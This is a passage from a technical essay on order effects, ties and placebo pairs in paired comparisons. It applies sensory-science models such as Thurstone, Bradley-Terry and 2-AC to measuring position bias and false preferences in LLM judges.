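The table shows what happens to the better item when b is 1 for every pair. The reversal rate is calculated assuming that the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent.

| Quality gap | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Without order effect | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 59.9% | 59% |
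| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 97.3% | 98.2% | 5% |

Moving an item from second to first place changes its win rate by 46 percentage points when the two items are equal in quality, but by only 4 points when the quality gap is 4. The higher reversal rates on ad placement could therefore occur even if b is no larger for similar responses.

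*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options at ten time horizons. The order of the options mattered most in the middle of the range, at one to five years for most model families. A constant b could also explain this result. If models clearly prefer one option at short horizons and the other at long ones, the two options are closest in value somewhere in between, where the same b changes the percentages most.

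The additive term is still an assumption, and another mechanism would call for a different correction. In an example from *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a model picks the first text in 80% of comparisons regardless of content, and in the other 20% it prefers text written by a language model 90% of the time. After balancing, the observed preference is 58%. The language model's text wins 98% of comparisons when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, and averaging the log-odds of those figures gives 77%, well short of the true 90%. Fortunately the two mechanisms leave different traces. If the judge ignores content on a fixed share of comparisons, position changes the win rate by the same number of points for every quality gap. With a constant b, the change shrinks as the gap grows, as it did in Mitchell's whiskey test. (People who guess only when they can't tell two whiskeys apart would produce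 that pattern too.)

### Estimating b from one verdict per order

A developer usually has only one verdict for each pair in each order. Unanimous verdicts give infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to pool many pairs. Butler and Whelan explain that when the analyst fits the Davidson-Beaver model by maximum likelihood, the expected number of wins matches the observed number, both for each item and for the first position.

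Reversed pairs offer a shortcut that needs no quality scores. The probability that A wins only when it comes first is proportional to e^(gap + b), and the probability that it wins only when it comes second is proportional to e^(gap − b). The gap cancels from their ratio, which is e^(2b). If F pairs reverse toward the first position and S toward the second, then

b ≈ ½ ln(F/S), with a standard error of about ½ √(1/F + 1/S)

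Applying the formula to the counts in *BayesJudge* gives −0.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.2 for GPT-4o-mini and −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On these estimates, the three judges would pick the first of two equally good summaries 43%, 24% and 3% of the time. The figure for Claude Haiku is rough because only one of its reversals favoured the first position. If none had, the estimate would be infinite. Liu and colleagues use a more general version of this method, with a statistical correction that keeps the estimate finite even then.

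Standard software can fit the full model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a package with an optional order effect. *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) presents a Bayesian alternative that gives usable estimates even when maximum likelihood does not. The bpcs package reverses the sign, so a positive order parameter means that the first item is at a disadvantage.

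### Which designs reveal b

Swapping is the simplest way to make b identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it, but there are others. Cai and colleagues show that b is identifiable exactly when the comparisons link all the items into one network and that network contains a loop in which the order effects do not cancel. To check a loop, the analyst goes round it from item to item, adding 1 for each comparison in which the item just left came first and subtracting 1 for each in which it came second. If the total is not zero, the order effects do not cancel.

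A swapped pair is a loop of two comparisons whose log-odds add up to 2b, where b is the order effect. Three items can also form a loop, with each pair shown in only one order. Suppose A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Each score enters the three log-odds once with a plus and once with a minus, so the scores cancel and the log-odds add up to 3b. Any other triangle also works, because each comparison around the loop contributes either +1 or −1 times b, and three such coefficients cannot add up to zero.

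Two common designs cannot separate the order effect from quality, however many comparisons the evaluator collects. If the evaluator compares several chatbots only with a fixed baseline that always comes second, there are no loops. If responses from new models always come before responses from old ones, the signs in every loop alternate between +1 and −1 and sum to zero, so the data cannot distinguish better new models from an advantage for the first position.

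Loops without swaps also work only if quality differences add up. A judge that truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would appear to have an order effect. Preference labels for training often contain no loops, because each prompt has its own two responses. The developer then has to swap at least some of the pairs or rely on a model that pools pairs with similar features.

Cai and colleagues also show why fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to order-averaged results is generally a mistake. Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the log-odds of the averaged win rates no longer add across pairs. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and the order effect b is 1. The averaged win rates for the two neighbouring pairs imply that A should beat C 83.3% of the time, but the averaged win rate for that pair is 84.2%. With b = 2, the figures are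 71.1% and 74.1%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three win rates exactly, though Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the misfit can be small.

The researchers tested their method on real judgments by asking 21 judges to compare responses from three collections (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM) in both orders, which produced over 410,000 judgments. The estimated b differed between judges in both size and sign. The researchers then discarded 95% of the swapped copies for the five most order-sensitive judges. A pooled model without an order term became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while the models with one remained stable. The researchers left out ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgments and may also carry information about position.

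### Biased judges and undiscerning judges

Some developers fit a Bradley-Terry model in which each judge has a slope, a number that shows how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts. They may then drop judges with low slopes or give them less weight. Liu and colleagues call the slope "sensitivity", but it describes a judge, whereas δ describes the distance between two items. Their model is

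log-odds that the first response wins = slope × (s_first − s_second) + b

with a separate slope and b for each judge, plus terms for length and model family. Without b, a judge with a strong order effect looks like one that can't tell good responses from bad.

Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets. In one dataset, Llama 4 Scout's slope rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when they accounted for its order effect. Averaging the two orders was no substitute for this adjustment. It left Llama 4 Scout's slope at 54% of the adjusted value, although the median for 15 judges was 93%. In three of the four datasets, the adjustment changed which three judges had the lowest slopes.

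Across those 15 judges, the ratio of unadjusted to adjusted slope closely matched 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both slopes come from the same verdicts and the match follows almost entirely from the algebra when order is balanced and quality gaps are small.

Prediction is a better test. On verdicts that Liu and colleagues had held back, the order term reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23%. Much of that gain may come from predicting which position a biased judge will choose, which is little evidence about quality. For human votes on MT-Bench, the loss fell by only 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604. The adjustment also corrected one swap in the ranking of six chatbots, placing GPT-4 above Claude v1, as the human voters did.

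The adjustment can't recover a preference that isn't in the verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its adjusted slope was zero.

### When the order effect depends on the items

Both *DIAL* and *OSCAR* give each judge a single order effect, b, but the effect may vary from pair to pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found an order effect that appeared when only one response displayed citations. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) notes that the standard models with order effects and ties fit real data poorly, so analysts seldom use them. His model, designed for chess tournaments, lets the order effect grow with the strength of the players.

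*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that language models forced to choose between two options express indifference by always picking the same position. The order effect would then be large for evenly matched options and absent for other pairs. The paper supports this by reporting that averaging both orders made its preference models better at predicting new choices. But averaging also removes the directional bias from a constant order effect b, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

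Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose b varied randomly between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 1, then fitted a model that assumed b was constant. The rank correlation between estimated and true scores fell modestly, from about 0.98 to 0.93. However, they drew the variation independently of quality. A bias that systematically helps one kind of response would be more harmful.

Psychophysics offers a more specific alternative. According to the sensation-weighting model, which Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, applied to judgments of duration, people do not compare two stimuli directly. They combine each stimulus with an internal reference level, and the first and second stimuli can have different weights. With a single reference level R, weights w₁ and w₂, and a constant u for any general leaning toward the first position,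 the felt difference in favour of the first item is

w₁(s_first − R) − w₂(s_second − R) + u

If this difference determines the log-odds, the swap formulas give

½ (log-odds when first + log-odds when second) = ½ (w₁ + w₂) × quality gap

b = (w₁ − w₂) × (average quality of the pair − R) + u

Here b depends on how good the two items are on average. Suppose w₁ is 0.8, w₂ is 1.2, and both R and u are zero. For two good responses with scores of 1.4 and 1.0, b is −0.48, and the better one wins 48% of the time when it comes first and 71% when it comes second. For two poor responses with scores of −1.0 and −1.4, b is +0.48 and the percentages are reversed. Across an equal mix of both kinds of pair, the judge would appear to have no order effect.

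The evidence for unequal weights comes from studies of simple sensations. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* suggests that people comparing two vibrations may replace their memory of the first with the average of the vibrations they have felt. In *Time-order-errors and duration ranges in the Episodic Temporal Generalization task*, an order effect for very short sounds appeared only when the experiment had more trials, perhaps because a reference level takes time to form. An LLM judge that receives each pair in a fresh call has no earlier trials to average, so any reference level would have to come from its training or its prompt. It is still worth testing whether the weighting formula describes LLM judges' choices, even if the human explanation doesn't apply to them.

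Swapping still works when the order effect b varies from pair to pair, because averaging the log-odds over both orders removes each pair's b. Designs that show each pair in only one order need b to be the same throughout the loop, so this variation undermines them.

### Testing for an interaction

To test whether the order effect varies between items, an analyst can fit three models to the same judgments and compare them. The third model comes from Butler and Whelan, who treat a sports team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors. Applied to these judgments, it gives each item a strength f when it comes first and a strength g when it comes second.

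| Model | Log-odds that i, shown first, beats j | Free parameters for 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Constant order effect | s_i − s_j + b | 20 |
| Sensation weighting | w₁s_i − w₂s_j + u | 21 |
| Separate strengths | f_i − g_j | 39 |

Each model is a special case of the one below it. The difference f − g is the same for every item if the order effect is constant, and rises or falls steadily with quality if the effect follows sensation weighting. The analyst can compare the models with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The test of unequal weights needs one extra parameter and the test of separate strengths needs 19, so the test of unequal weights can detect its particular pattern with fewer judgments. A negative result may only reflect a shortage of data, as Butler and Whelan point out about home advantage.

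Judgments about the same prompt are not independent, and ignoring this makes chance variation look like an interaction. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time when every judgment was treated as independent, compared with 94% to 95% when judgments were grouped by prompt. An analyst testing for an interaction should therefore resample whole prompts rather than individual judgments.

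To check whether a feature such as citations changes the order effect, the analyst can split the swapped pairs into those with and without the feature and calculate ½ ln(F/S) for each group. If the two values differ by much more than their standard errors, the feature changes the order effect.

Repeated calls in the same order can also help distinguish a varying order effect from random noise. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt and its order effect b is constant, swapping the order can reverse the verdict only for pairs whose quality gap is smaller than b, and every reversal favours the same position. For such a consistent judge, reversals in both directions mean that b varies between pairs. GPT-5.4's reversals on ad placement favoured each position about equally, but only repeated calls could show whether noise or a varying order effect caused them.

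## Preferences between identical items, and the use of ties

Mitchell and Day both included a pair of identical samples in their experiments on order, and sensory scientists have since adopted such a pair as a control, called the placebo pair. The experimenter serves two portions of the same product under different codes, in addition to the target pair under study. Any preference within the placebo pair must come from something other than a difference between products.

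Testers who use placebo pairs usually let the assessor answer "no preference", which ASTM International's current preference standard permits as an alternative to forced choice. "No preference" is the only sensible answer to a placebo pair, yet most consumers don't give it.

### Preferring one of two identical chips

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, served placebo pairs, which are pairs of identical samples, to more than 2,000 consumers. With potato chips, about 30% answered "no preference" and the rest named a favourite. Placing the "no preference" option first, second or third on the answer sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose this option less often than Americans did. Earlier work had reported that 40% chose one sample, 40% chose the other and 20% had no preference, but Jeon and colleagues did not always find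 this split.

Two chips from the same bag are never quite the same, so some of these people may have noticed a real difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answers also depended on which options people were given. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, up to about 60% of consumers chose a "no preference" option.

In psychology, demand characteristics are features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. Someone given two samples with different codes and asked "Which do you prefer?" will reasonably assume that the samples differ. Ticking a single "no preference" box may then feel like admitting failure, while offering several such boxes may make that answer seem normal.

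The response format also affects how often people state false preferences. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that a majority of consumers stated preferences between identical chips, orange juices and cookies. The study compared a direct preference question with two rating scales, on which giving both samples the same rating counts as no preference. The scales produced slightly fewer false preferences, with the fewest on a six-point scale. The researchers attributed this to the scale's small number of categories, not to a change in how consumers made their decisions. Two slightly different impressions are more likely to get the same rating on a coarse scale, so a coarse scale will also hide some real preferences.

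*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes two uses for placebo answers. The tester can compare them statistically with the answers to the target pair, or can drop every consumer who stated a preference between identical samples. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) reports that dropping these consumers often leaves only 20–35% of the original sample. This follows from the figures above, since only 30% can remain if 70% state a false preference. To end up with the 94 assessors in ASTM International's chocolate example, a tester would have to recruit about 270 to 470 people.

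The people who remain may not be better assessors. Suppose everyone has the same 30% chance of answering "no preference" on a placebo pair. The 30% who pass the screen are then just lucky, and they will state a preference on 70% of later placebo pairs. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues gave 90 consumers three kinds of preference test. Even people who answered consistently within one test were inconsistent from one test to another, so luck probably plays a part.

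A solution that keeps more of the sample is to change what the test seems to demand. Xia and colleagues reversed the demand characteristics with unusual instructions and questions, and kept 80–90% of their sample. Sung and colleagues lost fewer consumers when some response options referred to buying the product instead of liking it. These are large improvements on the placebo pair, but instructions that make "no preference" the expected answer could also suppress genuine preferences, and a placebo pair cannot be used to detect that.

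### A threshold for naming a winner

Thurstone's model, as presented so far, always produces a winner because two fluctuating impressions are almost never exactly equal. The 2-AC ("2-alternative choice") model allows ties. *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (2012) describes it with two parameters, the sensitivity δ and a criterion τ. The assessor names a winner only when the felt difference is larger than τ.

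Let D be the impression of A minus the impression of B on one occasion. D is normally distributed with mean δ and variance 2, as in the forced-choice model. A wins if D is above τ, B wins if D is below −τ, and anything in between is a tie:

P(B wins) = Φ((−τ − δ)/√2)

P(B wins or tie) = Φ((τ − δ)/√2)

To estimate the parameters, the analyst converts the two observed shares into normal deviates, u for "B wins" and v for "B wins or tie", and solves for

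τ = (v − u)/√2

δ = −(u + v)/√2

Suppose 40% choose A, 20% have no preference and 40% choose B. Then u is the normal deviate for 0.40, which is −0.253, and v is the deviate for 0.60, which is +0.253. Because u and v cancel in the formula for δ, δ = 0, and τ = 0.507/√2 ≈ 0.36. The assessors have no overall preference and name a winner whenever they feel a difference larger than about a third of a noise unit.

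If the split is instead 50/18/32, u is −0.468 and v is 0, so δ and τ are both 0.468/√2 ≈ 0.33. The criterion has hardly changed, but A would now get 59% of the votes in a forced choice. If the 40/20/40 split came from a placebo pair and the 50/18/32 split from the target pair, a single criterion and a modest preference for A would explain both. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) provides a method for analysing both kinds of pair in one model.

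Precise estimates need a lot of data. With 100 answers split 50/18/32, the standard error of δ is about 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.66. In a small example by Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff (2023), six people choose A, two choose B and two have no preference. The estimate of δ is 0.77, with a standard error of 0.54.

δ is zero by design on a placebo pair, so the share of ties is enough to calculate τ. The table shows τ for Jeon and colleagues' chips and for the grapefruit juices that Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues served to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese in *Biases in paired preference tests* (2019).

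| Placebo pair | "No preference" | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit juice, Japanese consumers | 9% | 0.16 |
| Grapefruit juice, American consumers | 24% | 0.43 |
| Potato chips, one "no preference" option | about 30% | 0.54 |
| Potato chips, two or three options | up to about 60% | 1.19 |

Analysts can also use a placebo pair to measure the order effect. If they treat the first sample as A and the second as B, a placebo split of 50/18/32 means the first position has an advantage of 0.33. Hasegawa and colleagues checked whether people favored a position or the sample with the higher code number, and found no clear sign of either bias.

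The Bradley-Terry model also has versions that allow ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the main ones to P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967), who used a threshold like τ, and to Roger Davidson (1970), who made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths. For the 50/18/32 split, the gap between A and B is 0.38 in Rao and Kupper's model and 0.45 in Davidson's.

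The choice between these models matters when a developer discards ties, as many do. If Davidson's model is right, the remaining answers still follow an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. If the judge uses a threshold, discarding ties exaggerates the winner's lead. For example, when δ and τ both equal 1, 50% of answers favor A, 42% are ties and 8% favor B. A would win 76% of forced choices, but it wins 86% of the answers that aren't ties.

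### Identicality norms

An identicality norm is the split of answers a tester should expect when people compare identical items in a given product category and population. If the norm for chips is 40/20/40, the tester compares the target pair's answers with that split instead of assuming that people without a preference will say so.

Comparing results with the norm can also reveal that consumers disagree with each other. Suppose two different recipes get 45/10/45. That is half as many ties as identical samples get, which suggests that some people really prefer A and about as many prefer B. In a forced choice, both the different recipes and the identical samples would come out at 50:50. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove a general version of this for preference learning, showing that anonymous forced choices identify the overall direction of preference but not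 how many people were indifferent.

Zhang, Halim and colleagues (2016), in *Paired Preference Tests*, extend the idea by asking consumers how strongly they prefer a sample. They treat answers to the placebo pair as noise and answers to the target pair as signal plus noise. They calculate d′ separately for the people who chose each product, so that the two groups' opposing preferences don't cancel out.

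*Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) shows that an earlier test against the norm raises too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a tester compares 100 consumers with a norm, using an ordinary chi-squared test that treats the norm as exact and should give 5% false alarms. If the norm comes from only 100 other consumers, it has as much sampling error as the new data, and the false-alarm rate is about 22%. With a norm based on 1,000 consumers, the rate is still about 7%. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests by simulation and identified two that control false alarms at ordinary sample sizes and still detect real preferences.

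Norms do not transfer easily between populations either. If 45% of Japanese consumers preferred one juice, 45% preferred the other, and 10% declared a tie, a tester using the American norm of 24% ties for identical items would conclude that the market is divided. But the Japanese norm is 9%, so two identical juices would produce about the same answers. An LLM judge would presumably need a separate norm for every prompt, since the wording of the instructions determines when it may declare a tie.

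### Equal sensitivity, different percentages correct

Because τ depends so much on the question, the share of correct answers is a poor measure of how well a judge can tell two items apart. Sensory scientists encountered this problem as the paradox of discriminatory non-discriminators, which arose in tests with three samples, two identical and one slightly sweeter. Some assessors who fail to pick the odd one out can still identify the sweetest sample more often than they would by chance.

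Thurstone's model explains why assessors given three samples, two of them identical, can name the sweetest more reliably than they can find the odd one out. Suppose the identical samples make impressions of 0 and 2 on an assessor, and the sweeter one makes an impression of 2.5. The assessor correctly names the sweetest, but picks the sample at 0 as the odd one out because it is furthest from the others. When the average impressions of the two products differ by one standard deviation (δ = 1), people find the odd sample 42% of the time and the sweetest 63% of the time, although a guess is right a third of the time in both tests. With the same δ, they pick the sweeter of two samples 76% of the time. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* covers ten such methods and explains that δ is, in theory, the same whichever one the tester uses.

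Allowing ties changes the percentage in the same way. An assessor with δ = 1 picks the better sample 76% of the time when τ is 0 but only 50% of the time when τ is 1, even though the assessor's ability is the same.

Signal-detection theory makes the same separation for yes-or-no decisions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which examines when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

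d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

H is the share of cases where the model should act and does, out of all cases where it should. FA is the share where it acts but shouldn't, out of all cases where it shouldn't, and z converts a share into a normal deviate. A model with H = 84% and FA = 16% has d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion of 0. A more cautious model with H = 50% and FA = 2.3% also has d′ = 2, but its criterion is 1. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the neutral model is right 84% of the time and the cautious one 74%.

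Recent experiments suggest that the distinction between the criterion and d′ is useful for language models, to some extent. *Represented but misread* (2026) varied the base rate stated in the prompt and the order of the answer options. Changing the stated base rate reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the answers were not all the same, but reliably shifted d′ in only three of them. Changing the order of the options shifted the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and its prompt together, not of the model alone.

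Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, is a less clean way to shift the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions in 168,000 trials, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as its confidence. Temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity, although he had predicted that it would change only the criterion. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 made confidence a better guide to whether an answer was correct, even as one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes the answer that the model then assesses, whereas an assessor's caution in a taste test doesn't change the sample.

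Cacioli also argues that separating sensitivity from criterion reveals differences that ordinary calibration measures miss. His example is Mistral 7B, which had a higher estimated sensitivity than Llama 3 8B (1.97 against 1.39) despite worse calibration. However, this result depends on the analysis. Grouping the confidence scores differently lowers Mistral's estimate to about 1.5, and a measure that doesn't assume normal distributions puts Llama ahead. The models were not comparing pairs of responses, so the study supports the method more than any particular conclusion about LLM judges.

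### What duplicate responses show about LLM judges

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges the equivalent of a placebo pair. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The study used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred response and worse ones. Each judge compared the preferred response with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a worse response of similar length.

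Two judges, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.6 35B, compared 102 pairs of identical responses under two wordings. The neutral wording asked for the better response, or a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. The strict wording allowed a winner only if it had a "material quality advantage", and asked for a tie when the evidence was insufficient. Both judges declared a tie on every pair under both wordings, which is much more consistent than people are when they compare identical potato chips.

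Frequent ties on placebo pairs do not mean that the judges had a high criterion. Under the neutral wording, Qwen2.5 declared only one tie in 204 comparisons of different responses, which implies a τ of about 0.01. A judge with that criterion should declare a tie on fewer than 1% of placebo pairs, but Qwen2.5 did so on 100%. The 2-AC model with a single τ clearly does not fit these results.

Thurstone's general law suggests why. Two portions of the same juice produce two impressions, each with its own noise. A language model has both texts in its prompt and can match them word for word, so its impressions of the two are presumably perfectly correlated (r = 1). If their standard deviations are also equal, the term under the square root in Thurstone's law is σ² + σ² − 2σ² = 0, so noise can't make the two impressions differ. Duplicate responses can therefore show that a judge is broken, but they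 can't measure its criterion or provide a norm for responses that differ.

A better placebo pair for an LLM judge would contain two different texts of equal quality. Usami and colleagues built 60 such pairs in a smaller exploratory study. The two responses in each pair met the same checklist items in different words, and each judge saw each pair in both orders. All three judges had declared a tie on all 40 calls with identical, non-blank texts.

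| Judge | Same response won twice | Same position won twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen almost never declared a tie once the wording differed. Llama's choices depended almost entirely on the order of the responses. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same response in both orders on 27 pairs, but some of those choices may reflect a real difference in quality that the checklist left out.

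Among identical pairs, Llama chose a winner only when both responses were blank, and it did so in all 80 of those calls. An earlier version of the paper pooled them with the 40 calls on ordinary text and reported a false-preference rate of 67%. The 80 calls repeated just two prompts, one with empty responses and one with spaces, so they show a fault in handling blank input but provide very little evidence about how Llama judges real answers.

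Placebo pairs made of computer code can be proved equivalent. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct programs written differently and one faulty program, and checked the programs on every permitted input. Three newer judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, declared a tie on every pair of equivalent programs in both orders. They also nearly always chose the correct program over the faulty one. This test is much easier than deciding whether two pieces of advice are equally helpful, because the tasks came from only eight simple templates and equivalence in code is a matter of fact.

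### When strict wording costs too much

The strict wording performed less well in the comparisons with worse responses. Usami and colleagues counted a judge as useful if the lower confidence bound on how often it chose the preferred response was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures. Both judges met this threshold with the neutral wording but not with the strict wording, where the lower bounds were 53.9% for Qwen2.5 and 74.5% for Qwen3.6.

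The table gives the verdicts from 204 calls in each condition, together with δ and τ calculated from those counts with the 2-AC formulas. (One strict Qwen2.5 verdict was unreadable.)

| Judge and wording | Correct | Tie | Wrong | δ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 1.33 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.6, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.66 | 0.05 |
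| Qwen3.6, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 1.35 | 0.19 |

For Qwen2.5, the strict wording mostly raised the criterion. Its wrong choices fell by more than half, and the change in its sensitivity could be due to chance. Qwen3.6 declared more ties but also made more wrong choices, which a higher criterion alone would not cause. Its estimated sensitivity fell, though this could also be due to chance. These estimates are rough because they treat all the pairs as equally difficult. Usami and colleagues decline to say whether the threshold or the judges' ability had changed.

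The problem did not recur with newer judges. On the same 102 prompts, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b passed the usefulness test under both wordings. However, under the neutral wording, gpt-oss preferred one of two identical responses in 2 of the 102 pairs. That is only 2%, but with so few pairs the upper confidence bound is 6%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set.

The citation study, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested five prompts of increasing strictness, meant to stop judges from rewarding citations for their own sake. It used 100 pairs in which both responses gave the same correct answer, but one displayed citations and left out a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete response in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the complete response was better.

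| Judge | No warning about citations | Ignore citation formatting | Correctness first | Strictest | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

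Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The judges hardly ever chose the incomplete response, so a developer who looked only at wrong choices would have missed the problem.

The collapse under the strictest prompt mostly reflects judges following instructions, since the prompt told them to declare a tie if both final answers were correct and the responses differed only in matters such as supporting detail. In terms of the 2-AC model, the prompt may have changed the quality being compared rather than the criterion, because two correct answers are equally correct. The results for the "correctness first" prompt are more worrying. It still allowed judges to break ties on completeness, yet Claude's agreement fell to 71.5% and Gemma's to 43%.

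*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes three meanings of a tie:

- The responses are equivalent, and a tie is the correct verdict.
- The difference is so slight that people also hesitate. On 100 pairs of this kind, at least one annotator declared a tie on 96%, and under the two middle prompts the three commercial judges declared ties in 93% to 99.5% of their verdicts.
- People see a clear difference and the judge doesn't report it. Under "correctness first", Claude declared a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs with a missing step, and an annotator had done so on only five of those 42.

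Results from the two-step method, in the last column of the table, show that the judges could still tell the responses apart. In the first call, the judge reduces both responses to records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, and leaves out the citations. In the second call, it compares the records. This costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The judge already notes missing support while filling in the fields, so part of the verdict may come from that step rather than the comparison.

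### Ties that come from the scale

A developer can also get ties without offering a tie option, by asking the judge to score each response separately and comparing the scores. This resembles Kim and colleagues' rating scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared the same responses directly and could still declare a tie, it did so for only 3.9% of pairs. Where the scores had tied but the reference standard favoured one response, GPT-5 picked that response 78.5% of the time in direct comparison, so it could detect a difference in most of those pairs.

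*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with two smaller judges. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the two responses to a question almost equally, with average differences of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. In direct comparisons they still picked winners, but often changed their choice when the same comparison was repeated. Forcing a choice seems to have turned the judges' indifference into unstable preferences, as it does with consumers.

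The two studies are compatible, since equal scores can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the scale is too coarse. Human ties also provide some information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. As a threshold model predicts, ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, with a median of 21% among the closest pairs. The paper's main conclusion, that separating such chatbots takes thousands of judgments, still held when each tie was counted as half a vote for each side.

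### Pairing each placebo with a known difference

A judge that always answers "tie" would get every placebo pair right, so a developer also has to test the same judge, with the same prompt, on pairs that have a known winner. Usami and colleagues' design is a good one to follow because the preferred response appears in both kinds of pair, so a judge's failure on one kind can't be due to an unusual topic or length.

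The known differences should include small ones. In the checklist study, a strict prompt cut Qwen2.5 32B's false preferences between equally good responses from 26% to zero, but its success at spotting a single missing item fell from 94% to 50%. With the original prompt, it was always right when five items were missing, so a test of only such obvious differences could not show how well it detects small ones.

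They should also cover each kind of task separately. In a larger test with 485 prompts, Qwen3.5 35B preferred neither copy in any duplicate pair and chose the preferred response in 80% of its strict verdicts, but in only 38% on prompts with precise formatting instructions.

Placebo pairs take little work to make. If a judge declares a tie on all 59 pairs in a representative sample, we can be 95% confident that its false-preference rate is below 5%. Writing different responses of equal quality takes more work, because people have to confirm that they are equal.

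Once a developer has both sets of results, the choice of wording depends on how harmful a tie is compared with a wrong label. For Qwen2.5, the strict wording removed 18 bad verdicts, counting the unreadable one as bad, and added 66 ties. It is worth using only if a tie is less than about 27% as harmful as a wrong label, which depends partly on whether the training method can learn from ties. For Qwen3.6, the strict wording produced more ties and more wrong labels, so the neutral wording was better regardless of how harmful ties are compared with wrong labels.

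## Fatigue, carryover and contrast

Swapped pairs and placebo pairs show how a judge handles two items in isolation. But an assessor who tastes several samples in one sitting brings that history to each new judgment, and sensory scientists distinguish several ways in which it can matter:

- Adaptation weakens a sensation that continues or repeats, so a second spoonful of honey seems less sweet than the first. Fatigue weakens attention instead.
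- Carryover is the effect of one sample on a later judgment, such as a bitter aftertaste.
- Contrast makes an item seem better beside a worse one, even if the sensation itself hasn't changed.

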